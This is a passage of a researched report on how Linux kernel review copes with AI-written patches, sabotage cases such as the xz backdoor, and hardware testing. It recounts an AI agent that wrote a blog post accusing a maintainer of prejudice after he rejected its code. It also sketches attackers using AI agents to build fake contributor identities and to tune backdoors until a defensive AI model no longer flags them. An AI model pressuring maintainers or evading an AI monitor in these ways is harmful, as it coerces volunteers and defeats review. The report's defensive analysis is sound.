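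Developers working alone found half of the planted problems in the median review. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of them on average. If developers and GPT-4 had missed problems independently, together they would have found about 71%, because the developers would have caught half of the 58% that GPT-4 missed. However, developers who started from GPT-4's reviews still found only half.

Some of that shortfall was unavoidable because some problems are easy for both people and machines to find. But the developers also focused on the code GPT-4 had flagged. They commented on 484 different lines of code across all the reviews they wrote alone, but on only 371 when they started from GPT-4's comments. They kept 89% of the issues it had raised and added hardly any of the planted problems it had missed. Its comments mostly gave them a longer list of minor complaints. In one program, GPT-4 missed an error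 that made a conversion to base 16 use base 8, while a typical comment suggested explaining code that was already clear.

The developers do not seem to have put less effort into reviews when they had help. Reviews took 42 minutes on average without help, 56 minutes with GPT-4's comments and 57 minutes with the complete list, though the differences were not statistically significant. Developers who received the complete list kept nearly all of it, but they spent time reading and checking it. So the danger in this experiment was misdirected attention. Developers could spend just as long on the code and still miss what the AI had missed.

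Tufano and colleagues recommend that people read the code first and consult the AI afterwards. For a kernel subsystem, that would mean withholding the AI's comments until a human had replied to the patch. But a maintainer would then spend time on faults that the author could have fixed after an automatic comment. Sending the AI's comments only to the author might avoid both problems, but the experiment did not test that.

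Each condition had only 24 reviews, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from GPT-4. The model is also old, and a current AI reviewer may find many more of the planted problems. The condition with the complete list shows that people will relay good comments, so a better AI should raise the total number of problems reported. It would not necessarily restore the human's independence, because the remaining faults would be those the AI cannot detect, and a reviewer who follows its comments would have trouble finding them.

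A session of under an hour also gives little evidence about habits. A maintainer who has seen a thousand AI comments may have learned which kinds to ignore, or may have stopped looking for problems the AI didn't raise. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost* still listed automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine instead of one's own judgement, and reviewer fatigue among the subjects that need controlled and field studies. Tests of AI reviewers alone, such as Sashiko's on past kernel bugs, cannot measure either one because they leave out the person who reads the comments.

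### Maintainers judge patches that passed the tests

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether maintainers catch problems in AI-written patches that automatic tests miss. It used SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark that gives an AI agent real problems reported in open-source projects and uses automatic tests to decide whether its patches solve them. METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a tool that produces documentation) and pytest (a testing tool) to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

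Depending on the model, the maintainers refused between half and two-thirds of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests. METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR concluded that roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests would not be merged.

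The adjustment is rough. With only 47 patches, chance could shift the 68% by about 13 percentage points in either direction. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human patches, which would have inflated that figure. Still, current maintainers turned down about a third of the patches their projects had once accepted. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the refusals were probably over minor points on which maintainers differ.

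The maintainers refused AI-written patches for three main reasons. Some patches passed the tests but did not solve the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. The rest worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, often failed at the central task. Later Claude models failed the automatic tests less often, and more of the remaining objections concerned code quality. GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Claude models.

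The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so maintainers may well refuse a smaller share of patches from the agents people use now. METR does not claim that the models it tested were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas kernel developers can revise a patch after review. Other conditions favoured the AI. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for, and METR removed leftover debugging files before the maintainers saw the patches.

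OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. Contamination is unlikely to explain why maintainers refused the patches, because a model that remembered the fix a project had accepted should have written a patch that satisfied the maintainers and passed the tests.

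The original human fixes were also small, changing about 17 lines on average, so many were closer in size to the network-card fix than to a new driver. But these projects are libraries and tools that developers can test on an ordinary computer. Passing the tests is probably weaker evidence that a patch works for a driver, whose faults may appear only on a particular device.

Above all, the maintainers knew that their decisions had no consequences. They may have been more generous because nobody would later have to repair a clumsy patch they accepted, or stricter because refusing a patch would not disappoint a contributor or leave users with the bug. Real decisions are hard to study openly, because maintainers who know about an experiment may review patches differently. Researchers at the University of Minnesota observed real kernel maintainers, but without their consent.

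## What three sabotage cases show

Three public cases show how the defences around the Linux kernel have held up against real or simulated sabotage. In 2003, somebody broke into a server and altered a copy of the kernel source. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent maintainers flawed patches under false names. In 2024, an attacker who had become a maintainer of the compression library xz hid a backdoor in it, a secret way into other people's computers. Only the Minnesota patches went through the kernel's ordinary review.

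### The altered copy of 2003

At the time, kernel developers kept the main copy of their source code in BitKeeper, a commercial program from the company BitMover. Some of them disliked it, so BitMover also published an automatic copy, called a mirror, in another system, CVS. Every night BitMover's software exported the main copy, sent the changed files to a public server and compared checksums at both ends. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file.

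In early November, one file in the mirror did not match the original. McVoy (2003), writing for BitMover in *BK2CVS problem*, told the kernel mailing list that somebody seemed to have broken into the server and edited the mirror directly. The edit carried the name of David Miller, a trusted developer who denied making it, and lacked the reference that the export attaches to every genuine change. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* describes this reference as a pointer to the record of the change's approval, and concludes that the culprit will probably never be known.

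McVoy at first called the edit annoying but "not a big deal". When another developer asked what had changed, McVoy posted the two added lines, and within half an hour two readers recognised them as a backdoor. The lines looked like a routine check for invalid requests, but one missing character meant a program making a particular invalid request would gain full control of the computer. McVoy admitted he had missed this.

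The checksums exposed the change before anyone had to understand the code, and people then worked out what it did. They had a big advantage over an ordinary reviewer because they had only two lines to read and knew that an intruder might have written them. In the experiments by Braz and colleagues, people also found far more flaws when they knew to look for security problems. If the same two lines had been in the middle of a long patch from a familiar contributor, a reviewer might well have mistaken them for the error check they resembled.

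McVoy said BitMover found and corrected the problem in less than 24 hours. Kernel developers disagreed about how dangerous it had been. Torvalds said the change could not have reached a release because he took patches only by e-mail or from other BitKeeper copies. Ted Ts'o agreed about official releases but thought a company that built its own version of Linux from the mirror might have shipped the backdoor. McVoy worried that someone who worked from the mirror could have sent in a patch that included it. That would have required a developer to include the backdoor by accident and a maintainer to accept the patch without asking what the two unrelated lines were for.

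Ts'o was more concerned that someone could forge an e-mail from a trusted developer and bury a subtle flaw among plausible changes, and that Torvalds might not notice. Ts'o wanted developers to sign their changes digitally so that anyone could verify later who had made them.

The kernel has since moved to Git, which Torvalds wrote in 2005. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and all the history before it, so anyone who updates from an altered copy is likely to find that its history no longer matches their own. Kernel developers therefore get much of the protection of BitMover's nightly check through their daily work. Git cannot detect whether a commit that arrived by the proper route is malicious.

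### The Minnesota patches

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu asked whether an outsider could get a dishonest commit accepted through the proper route. They called their method "hypocrite commits", patches that appear to fix a small problem but also introduce a vulnerability.

The researchers said that as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, supplied a correct patch and asked the maintainer not to apply the first one. They said the maintainer agreed in all three cases. If their account is accurate, review missed all three flaws, and only the researchers' warnings kept them out of the kernel.

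The Technical Advisory Board of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports kernel development, gives a very different account in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021). The board identified five patches that reached the public mailing lists in August 2020 under two invented names, George Acosta and James Bond.

| Patch | Time to first reply | What happened |
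|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 days | The maintainer accepted it. The researchers had meant it to be flawed, but the code was correct. |
| 2 | 7 hours | Maintainers rejected it. It copied a bad patch that someone had sent before. |
| 3 | 4½ hours | A reviewer saw that it was wrong and suggested how to correct it. |
| 4 | 6 days | The driver's maintainer found it incorrect and suggested another approach. The sender apologised. |
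| 5 | None | The maintainer ignored it because developers already knew the sender's name was false. The researchers said it was an honest fix. |

On this account, nobody approved a flawed patch. A maintainer accepted one patch, but it was harmless because the researchers had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works. After he accepted it, they asked about it and were told it was fine. The board could not explain why the researchers' paper still presented it as incorrect.

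The board's version is more convincing. Its members, several of them maintainers, had an interest in defending kernel review, but they linked to the public e-mails so that anyone could check. The university had reason to dispute the findings but confirmed them. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) added only four patches from a visiting student's account, none of which had entered the kernel. Wu and Lu (2020) had already apologised for a misleading abstract in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. Wu and Lu (2021) then withdrew the paper because they had done research on the kernel community without appropriate consent or approval.

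Three flawed patches are weak evidence for the board's conclusion that review had "worked as intended". Reviewers who catch only half of such patches would still catch three in a row one time in eight. These patches were also easier to catch than a capable attacker's would have been, because one was a copy of a known bad patch and the researchers did not always understand the code they were trying to break.

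The identity check did fail. A Signed-off-by line is supposed to come from a known person, but a commit under the false name "George Acosta" entered the kernel and stayed there for about eight months, until Kroah-Hartman asked for its removal because of the name. Reviewers also mistook the deliberately flawed patches for a beginner's errors, and one spent time teaching the supposed beginner how to do better. Developers publicly matched the e-mail threads to the study only in April 2021, five months after the paper came out.

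### What the re-review found

That April, after seven months of silence, the university's developers sent more patches of poor quality. A researcher said the patches were unrelated to the earlier study, but Kroah-Hartman suspected another experiment. He asked maintainers to reject everything from the university and began re-reviewing the university's patches that the kernel had already accepted. We can learn more about review from the results than from the five patches.

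The board and other developers re-read 435 commits and found 349 of them correct. They decided to revert or replace 39, including the sound patch from "George Acosta". Other developers had already fixed or removed another 25 faulty commits, and one author asked them to remove his own incorrect commit. Of the remaining 21, 12 changed code that no longer existed and nine dated from before the research group began.

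That makes 64 faulty commits, about 15% of the total. All of them had passed ordinary review, and 38 still hadn't been fixed when the re-review began. Most of the university's patches came from 2018 to mid-2020, so many of those 38 had probably been in the kernel for a year or more.

The board attributed only one of the 435 commits to the sabotage experiment and appears to have regarded the faulty ones as honest mistakes. But if honest mistakes can survive review and then years of use, so can a deliberate flaw that resembles one. A commenter in LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) suggested that an attacker who kept quiet about such patches would probably never be caught, and the 38 commits give that some support. The 15% figure shouldn't be applied to all kernel patches, because much of the group's work was small repairs to error handling, code that runs only when something else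 has gone wrong and that users seldom trigger.

The re-review was also a lot of work. It took two weeks, and another commenter counted 85 developers whom the board thanked for their help. Version 7.3 alone contains 43 times as many changes as they had to re-read. If maintainers lost trust in a large source of AI-written patches, such as one company's agents, they might not have enough people to re-review them.

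Honest contributors were hurt as well. LWN quoted a developer who told the university that he was now much less inclined to accept minor bug fixes from people he did not know. That would include the engineer with the three-line network-card fix.

### How xz got past everyone

The xz attacker had become a maintainer, so he did not need to deceive one with each patch. Lasse Collin had maintained the project largely alone. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send useful patches. The next year, people with little other public history complained on the project's public mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over some of the work. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that he had been able to give it only limited attention for some time. Jia Tan gradually took on more of the work. Many people who later studied the messages suspected that the complaints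 were part of the attack, though nobody has proved it.

Jia Tan would easily have passed the "are you serious?" test that Corbet described, and almost any other test of commitment, because he stayed for years, answered questions, and repaired bugs.

According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), the backdoor came in two releases of xz, version 5.6.0 in late February 2024 and 5.6.1 on March 9. The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use xz directly, but Debian and several other distributions (ready-made Linux systems) modify it in a way that makes it load xz. Even a perfect review of OpenSSH's own code would therefore have missed the backdoor.

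Code review did not catch the backdoor. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found that the attacker had split it into two parts. Most of it was in the project's public source history, disguised as test data files that a person cannot read as code. The part that activated it was only in the release archives, the packaged source files that distributions download and build, so even someone who read every change in the history would have missed it. Jia Tan, the attacker, was also the person who should have questioned the strange test files.

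Andres Freund, a software engineer who described himself as "not a security researcher", noticed over several weeks that logins on a development version of Debian used a surprising amount of processor time and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. In his measurements, even a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected Debian's package, then traced the delay to xz itself. He published his findings on March 29, about five weeks after the first compromised release.

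Because the source was open, others could help investigate at once. One developer had already extracted the hidden code, and another had written a script that checked whether a machine was likely to be vulnerable. Freund also noted that few distributions had adopted the two releases and that most of those were still testing them, so most servers never ran the backdoor.

Slow adoption limited the damage but did not reveal the sabotage. The distributions' caution was useful because someone else ran the new version early and investigated a half-second delay.

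Luck also played a large part in the discovery. The attacker's engineering mistakes caused the delay and the memory errors, and he had already used version 5.6.1 to work around some of the errors. With another month and more skill, he might have removed the symptoms before anyone looked into them.

### Jia Tan and the kernel

The kernel has its own version of the xz code, which it can use to unpack itself at start-up. On March 20, nine days before Freund's message, Collin (2024), in *[PATCH 00/11] xz*, sent 11 patches to update it. The first would have added him and Jia Tan to the file that names the kernel's maintainers. "Nowadays Jia Tan is the other maintainer," Collin explained. Several patches carried Jia Tan's Reviewed-by line, and one also carried his Signed-off-by as a co-author.

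These lines followed the kernel's rules. They named someone who knew the code and had worked on the project for years. Andrew Morton, the senior maintainer who received the patches, had put them in his tree, and they had been in linux-next "for a few days" when the disclosure came.

Less than four hours after Freund's message, Kees Cook, a kernel security developer, asked Morton not to take any code from Jia Tan, Collin or anyone else connected with the project until they understood what had happened. Corbet pointed out that the patches were already in linux-next. Morton confirmed that he had removed them about eleven hours after the disclosure. Collin, who was on holiday, thanked him and said none of the patches were urgent.

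In this case, the merge schedule protected the kernel more than code review did. The patches were still waiting for a merge window when the news came, so Morton could drop them before they reached Torvalds. Tests in linux-next had given no reason to suspect them.

Nobody showed that the kernel patches contained a backdoor, but people now read them with suspicion, which led to changes in the last patch. One reader noticed that it would have run text printed by the xz program as commands during a kernel build, so a compromised xz could have used it to tamper with the result. He acknowledged that a compromised xz could have interfered with the build in other ways too. Collin replied that the xz manual had long recommended this method, but he agreed that it was not ideal and replaced it. A day later he found a weakness in his replacement and changed it again.

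In July, Collin, in *[PATCH v2 01/16] MAINTAINERS*, listed only himself as maintainer, and the Reviewed-by line named Sam James, a developer of the Gentoo distribution. According to Phoronix's *Updated XZ Code For The Kernel Looks Like It's Ready For Linux*, the revised patches were then expected in version 6.12. If Freund had started looking two months later, Jia Tan might already have been an official kernel maintainer, listed in the file where developers look up whom to ask about the xz code.

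### Matching releases to reviewed source

BitMover exposed the 2003 attack by comparing the copy that people downloaded with the copy that developers had approved. Comparing the xz release archives with the project's public history might also have exposed the xz backdoor, because the line that started it was only in the archives.

The comparison is harder for a release archive than for a mirror. A mirror should be identical to the original, so any difference is suspicious. Release archives of older projects such as xz usually contain extra files that a tool generates to help users build the program. To check an archive properly, someone has to regenerate those files from the source at the point of release, using the same versions of the tools, then compare the result with the published archive and explain every remaining difference. The xz attacker hid his line among these extra files, where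 people expect differences and rarely read them.

A distribution can avoid much of this work by building directly from the source history. Freund observed that the malicious line was absent from the archives that GitHub appears to generate automatically from the repository. Kernel users are better off because they can regenerate a release archive from Git and compare it with the official one.

Other technical checks would have helped less. Anthony Liguori wrote in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma*, part of the discussion that followed Freund's message, that the attacker clearly had the release signing key. A digital signature like the ones Ts'o wanted in 2003 proves who made a file, so here it would have correctly identified the attacker. Some projects also have independent people build a program from the same source and check that the results are identical. That exposes a tampered build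 machine, but here everyone would have built the same backdoor from the same bad archive.

If the release had been required to match the public source history, Jia Tan would have had to put the whole attack there. He could still have approved it himself, but other people might have read it. For a project with one or two maintainers, those outside readers may be the only independent reviewers.

In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) propose looking for backdoors both when a commit arrives and when a project makes a release. They write that people have stopped the known attempts on widely used projects "only by luck and manual review". That describes xz well but is a little unfair to BitMover, whose software automatically compared the files every night.

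### The attacks that nobody has found

All three cases became public because somebody discovered the attack or the people behind it published it. A successful backdoor stays hidden, so these cases cannot show how often review stops an attack. The public would know of the same three cases if attackers had made three attempts in twenty years and all had failed, or if they had made thirty and 27 had succeeded unnoticed.

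No public case involves a skilled, patient attacker sending flawed patches through an ordinary kernel subsystem, though such a case would be the most useful evidence. The 2003 intruder avoided kernel review, Jia Tan attacked a different project, and the Minnesota researchers were not very skilled at sabotage.

The two serious attackers put the decisive part of their work where reviewers would not see it. Princeton CITP suggests that the 2003 intruder did so to avoid any chance of being noticed during the approval process. Review may have deterred both attackers, but a poorly protected server or an overworked maintainer may simply have been the easiest way in. If so, their choice is weak evidence of how good the reviewers were.

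### Cheaper identities and cheaper pressure

Jia Tan's approach took more than two years of real work. That probably protected most small projects, because few attackers can spend years on one target. An AI agent could now do much of the same work. It could fix bugs, answer questions politely at any hour and build a useful record under one name, while other agents did the same under a hundred more. If each identity had a 1% chance of becoming a maintainer somewhere, a hundred independent attempts would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. The 1% is invented, but it illustrates why an approach that rarely works becomes attractive when each attempt takes little effort.

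The kernel has some protection that xz lacked, because many of its maintainers work for known employers and meet at conferences. An agent cannot attend in person, although its operator could hire someone who can. This protection covers senior people better than occasional contributors. A plausible name and a working e-mail address were enough for the "George Acosta" commit, which was a small fix.

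AI could also improve the flawed patches. The Minnesota researchers failed with one patch because they did not understand the code around it, and a current LLM could explain that code. It could help an attacker look for side effects, such as slow logins, before anyone else noticed them.

AI also makes it easier to put pressure on maintainers. In February 2026 an AI agent offered a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, describes how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The project had marked the task as suitable for newcomers, but Shambaugh cited a requirement that contributions come from people, according to a report by The Register in the AI Incident Database. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused him of prejudice.

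In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh called this an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code, and the first case of its kind outside a laboratory. How far the agent acted by itself is less certain. A reader of Schneier's (2026) *Malicious AI*, which relayed the story, objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described a set-up with minimal supervision, according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, but the operator has an obvious reason to blame the agent.

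Whether the agent chose to attack Shambaugh or a person told it to makes little difference to a maintainer. Either way, writing the post took almost no human effort, and Shambaugh had to deal with a public accusation over a small patch. Nothing suggests that the code was malicious, so this was not an attempt at sabotage. But the post resembles the complaints that Collin received in 2022, and an attacker could use the same method deliberately, with dozens of accounts that each seem to belong to a different frustrated user.

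Shambaugh had some advantages over Collin because he shared the work with other maintainers, could point to a rule, and answered the attack by making it public. A maintainer who works alone has nobody to tell him that the complaints are unreasonable. He may also welcome any competent help, especially given the flood of patches in 2026. If a hundred strangers demand a faster release and one friendly contributor offers to take over the release work, the maintainer should check the friendly contributor.

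### Cheaper inspection

AI reduces the work for defenders too. The xz archives were public for five weeks, and apparently nobody compared them with the source history, most likely because the work is tedious and nearly always finds nothing wrong. An AI agent could make this comparison for every release of every package in a distribution. An ordinary program can list the differences, and the agent could then identify which ones the build tools created and pass the rest to a person.

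Agents could also investigate small oddities. Freund spent his own time on a delay that most people would have blamed on a busy machine. A distribution could have agents measure each new version of a package, look for the cause of any slowdown and report what they find. Some reports would be false alarms, and a person would have to judge the serious ones, but detection would not depend on one engineer's curiosity.

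An attacker with a copy of the defenders' AI model can test a backdoor in private and revise it until the model no longer flags it. This doesn't work against a file comparison, which shows any line that is in the release but not in the source, however innocent it looks. Projects would therefore benefit from requiring an exact match between release and source wherever they can, and using AI to judge the remaining differences and the reviewed source itself.

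Reviewers can also inspect old releases and their source histories, which are still available. AI tools have already found kernel bugs that people had overlooked for years. A systematic search for releases that do not match their source, or for commits whose effect differs from their stated purpose, could uncover sabotage that nobody has counted. Intent would be hard to prove, since a good backdoor looks like a mistake. But even if the search found only mistakes, maintainers would learn more from it about how often attackers succeed than they can from three failed attempts.

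## What testing on real hardware adds

A patch can do exactly what its author intended and still fail on the device, and a reviewer may not catch this by reading the code. The engineer's three-line fix for the network card depends on what the chip does when it wakes from sleep, so somebody has to test it by putting a computer with that card to sleep and waking it, probably many times.

### Where reading stops

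In 2026, Damien Le Moal, who helps maintain the kernel's code for SATA drives, described an AI bug report that was logical but contradicted the hardware specification. Drivers often omit a check because the specification rules out the situation it would catch. Someone who has only the code can therefore reason correctly and still report a bug that cannot happen. AI reviewers sometimes make a different mistake and invent details of a processor's design.

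Chips also deviate from their specifications. A developer in the discussion under *Distributions quote of the week* (Leemhuis, 2025) described a change to the code for DisplayPort adapters, which connect a computer to older monitors. Both the old and new code followed the standard, so a reviewer checking the change against it would have had no reason to object. But the change fixed some adapters and broke others, because one adapter worked only with data in blocks of 16 bytes and one of Apple's failed on blocks of that size.

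Timing problems are even harder to spot by reading code. Another developer in that discussion investigated printers that sometimes misbehaved on early Raspberry Pi computers. The fault appeared only over wifi, and plugging anything else into a USB port made it go away. A recording of the USB traffic showed that the computer was sending control packets a few microseconds faster than the standard allows.

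Manuals often don't cover such cases. Some manufacturers share theirs only with people who sign a confidentiality agreement. A developer who maintains simulated devices wrote that data sheets very often describe only what happens when the software does everything right. *Kernel development* (Corbet, 2008) quotes a touchpad driver developer who had left all the special features switched off because the hardware was too buggy. Humidity, sweat and plugging in the charger could all disrupt it.

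*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many bugs depend on hardware. It covers 200 fixed bugs that occur only when two activities overlap in an unlucky order. Ninety of them (45%) could not appear in the virtual machines (simulated computers) used by syzbot, the leading automatic test service for the kernel. Drivers contained 88 of the bugs, and 61 of those were in code that starts, suspends, resets or shuts down a device. The engineer's fix for waking the card is this risky kind of code.

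The researchers worked from commit messages and code without reproducing the bugs, and their two reviewers agreed only moderately on which ones needed special hardware. The sample contains only bugs that somebody found and fixed. Bugs on rarely tested devices are less likely to be in it, so the true share may be higher than 45%.

### The kernel that destroyed network cards

The cause of a hardware failure can be far from the driver, as kernel developers learned in 2008 while testing version 2.6.27. On August 8, David Vrabel reported that the first release candidate had corrupted the permanent memory of his Intel network card, which used the e1000e driver (bug-tracker entry *e1000e*, 2008). The card needs the data in this memory, such as its network address, to work. Launchpad's *2.6.27 e1000e driver places Intel ICH8 and ICH9 gigE chipsets at risk* warned owners they might need replacement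 parts.

A second user reported the same damage on August 24. In *e1000e corruption timeline and logs* (Jones, 2008), another user reported on September 25 that their card had failed at the end of August, less than 24 hours after they installed a test version of Ubuntu. But the bug was far down a long list of regressions, which didn't indicate that it ruined hardware. Corbet (2008) pointed out in *e1000e and the joy of development kernels* that distributions took more than a month to react. Most then withdrew the affected kernels.

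Developers first suspected the wrong causes. An older Intel driver had damaged cards when two parts of the kernel used the card's memory at once, so some expected the same fault. Others suspected the graphics software, because some cards had failed around the time of a graphics crash. Tests on real cards were misleading too. On October 3 Jiri Kosina reported that, with three patches to the network driver, hardware that used to fail within a few runs had survived several tens of runs. The patches did not fix the cause, though they may have changed the timing enough to hide it.

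Few volunteers will repeat a test that can destroy their computer's network card. Intel's engineers therefore took a box of cards into a laboratory and tested one kernel version after another, ruining a number of cards on the way. The search led them to ftrace, a tool that records which functions the kernel runs and has nothing to do with networking. Steven Rostedt, one of its developers, announced the discovery on October 15 in an e-mail copied on Launchpad (2008), Ubuntu's bug tracker. Intel's explanation, also on Launchpad, gives the sequence:

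1. Some other part of the kernel loads and runs its start-up code. Ftrace notes the addresses of its own hooks in that code, so that it can overwrite them later with instructions that do nothing.
2. The kernel discards the start-up code, which it no longer needs, but ftrace keeps the addresses on its list.
3. The network driver loads and asks for a range of addresses through which to control the card. On 32-bit computers, the kernel may give it the range that has just become free.
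4. Ftrace works through its list and writes to those addresses, which now control the card's permanent memory.
5. The write corrupts or erases part of that memory. The owner notices the next time the driver loads.

As a precaution, ftrace's developers used an instruction that writes to an address only if it holds the expected value. This works in ordinary memory, but the result is undefined for a device's control addresses, and Rostedt thought the instruction would probably write anyway.

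Developers first locked the card's memory against writing, before they knew the cause and before 2.6.27 came out. The first update, 2.6.27.1, then switched off the faulty part of ftrace with a three-line patch, and 2.6.28 contained a rewritten version. Developers found the cause 68 days after the first report, and more than half of that time passed before the organised search began.

Intel said the network driver was not to blame. Rostedt objected on Launchpad that the driver should never have left the card in a state where one stray write could destroy it. He was even glad that ftrace had caused the damage, because it did so regularly enough for people to track down the cause.

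In principle, a reader could have predicted the damage from the source code and the processor's documentation by working out how a tracing tool, a network driver and the way 32-bit kernels reuse addresses interacted. A current LLM might manage that if someone asked it the right question. In 2008, testers found the bug in the release candidates before the final version came out, but it damaged some of their network cards. The bug would have come to light sooner if the first reports had reached people who understood how serious they were.

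### Who tests what

Automatic services now run the first tests. Intel's 0-Day service tests developers' trees and patches from the mailing lists, and its robot replies by e-mail. The service also measures speed, and the kernel test robot (2024) attributed an 8.6% improvement on a large Intel server to a single change. In December 2025 the robot reported that a small clean-up of an Intel network driver did not compile. But compiling a driver doesn't require the device, so a successful build doesn't show whether the card wakes up.

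KernelCI, a Linux Foundation project, starts new kernels on real machines in many companies' laboratories. In early 2025 it counted 45 kinds of hardware in its start-up tests and more than 300 machines. Copeland's *Talk to KernelCI* now puts the number of hardware platforms at well over a hundred, though the two counts may not cover the same things. For one mainline version in August 2026, all 189 attempts to start a machine succeeded. Of the 37,828 further tests, 4,781 failed, so a failure means little until someone checks whether it is new.

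Linaro concentrates on long-term kernels and Arm processors. Its *LKFT Test Stats* lists about 150 million tests in 2025, which found 83 regressions, compared with 341 million tests and 110 regressions in 2023. Linaro also had fewer releases to check in 2025, but the number of tests fell faster than the number of releases.

Manufacturers test their own products most thoroughly. Intel runs every patch to its graphics drivers on machines of many generations before accepting it, and usually sends the first results within an hour. In February, Pielech (2026) announced that Intel had added a second family of network cards to the automatic tests of proposed networking patches. The same month, Kicinski wrote that a shortage of memory chips had delayed the addition of more machines for testing networking patches. Other companies keep their results private. A KernelCI talk in December 2025 described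 kernel testing as mostly internal and closed. Public figures therefore understate how much hardware is tested, and outsiders cannot tell which hardware the private tests cover.

Ordinary users test combinations of hardware that no laboratory has. A commenter on a post by Leemhuis, who tracks the kernel's regressions, said that drivers make up about half of the kernel and that most of them have no test suite. The commenter recalled that Torvalds once had a graphics fault on his laptop that another owner of the same model, with a different screen, did not have. Leemhuis advises people to test the first or second release candidate. He considers the sixth the last good chance to test, because developers often cannot fix problems found later before distributions adopt the new version.

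Individuals can also test updates to stable versions and add a Tested-by line. In February 2026 Luna Jernberg did so for a set of 781 patches, about eight hours after receiving the request, and named the processor and motherboard of the home computer she used. Her test is useful evidence that the update as a whole works on such a computer, but almost no evidence about patches for devices it lacks. The published version of another update, *ChangeLog 6.17.2* (2025), lists twelve testers, including Linaro's service.

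### Five people and eleven boards

Industrial systems depend on the Civil Infrastructure Platform, but its kernel team has only five people and supports 11 boards, according to *LWN.net Weekly Edition for December 18, 2025* (2025). The team maintains five kernel versions, each for at least ten years. The oldest, 4.4, dates from 2016, and its support ends in January 2027.

The team considers more than 1,000 patches a month for these kernels, which is about ten per person every working day. It also goes through about 2,000 entries a month from the public list of security flaws for version 6.1 alone. An automatic step first filters out entries about code that the platform's configuration leaves out, and people check the rest.

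The platform benefits from everyone else's testing because it accepts a patch only after the patch has entered the mainline. But a fix that works in a new kernel can fail in an old one, because the code around it is different. If AI tools double the number of fixes in the mainline, the team will have twice as many to consider and still only 11 boards for testing. A company that uses these kernels can test its own equipment, and it may be the only one that can test a particular railway signal or substation controller.

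### Hardware that nobody tests

Developers often do not know whether anyone still uses an old driver. In January 2026 a contributor wanted to remove a network driver's support for a type of expansion slot from the early 1990s. Simon Horman, who reviews networking patches, advised him to leave the driver alone unless he had hardware to test on.

AI has added to the work of maintaining such drivers. In April, Andrew Lunn proposed removing a group of network drivers, mostly for cards from the last century. They had needed little work until newcomers with AI tools, and programs that feed drivers random input, began to find bugs in them. Glaubitz (2026), a Debian developer, objected that hobbyists might still use the cards in old computers, and that maintainers could ignore the reports. Torvalds accepted a larger removal that cut 138,161 lines from the kernel, according to Slashdot.

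Lunn said that a driver could return if someone volunteered to maintain it. Lunn (2026) told another contributor that, by June, some old drivers that developers had considered removing had turned out to have users, and one had gained a new maintainer. Proposing to remove a driver is apparently one of the better ways to find users who follow the mailing lists, such as hobbyists, but the operator of a thirty-year-old control system may hear of the removal only years later.

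Some thinly tested hardware is still in use. Pebblebed, an investment firm, published an analysis of how long kernel bugs survive before someone fixes them. Bugs lasted longest, 4.2 years on average, in drivers for the CAN bus, which connects electronic parts in vehicles and industrial machines and is used to control that equipment. The average for graphics was 1.4 years. Pebblebed suggests that CAN gets less testing. Fewer people also use and read that code, which would also make bugs last longer.

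### A hardware test as a condition

Kroah-Hartman requires a hardware test for AI-generated fixes in drivers/staging, the directory of unfinished drivers where beginners practise. In April 2026 he refused an AI-generated patch there that added 52,564 lines and had no explanation. In July he criticised the sender of 61 patches to a Wi-Fi driver for not disclosing an LLM's help, including help with replacing one of the driver's cryptographic functions (Kroah-Hartman, 2026).

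His rule against AI-written clean-up patches followed in August, after what he called an "onslaught" of them, It's FOSS reported. The rule allows security fixes if the sender has first tested the fix "on the actual hardware for the driver" and describes the test, according to Linux Magazine's *NEWS* (2026). Kroah-Hartman gave no data for his estimate that at least a third of LLMs' security findings are wrong or harmful, but even a much lower share would justify asking for a test when a maintainer does not own the device.

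In a good test, the sender triggers the bug with the old driver, then shows that the same steps cause no failure with the patched one. If the AI's report was wrong, the sender should be unable to trigger the bug, and will learn this before using any of a maintainer's time. Checking only that the device still works after the patch is much weaker, because a useless patch would pass.

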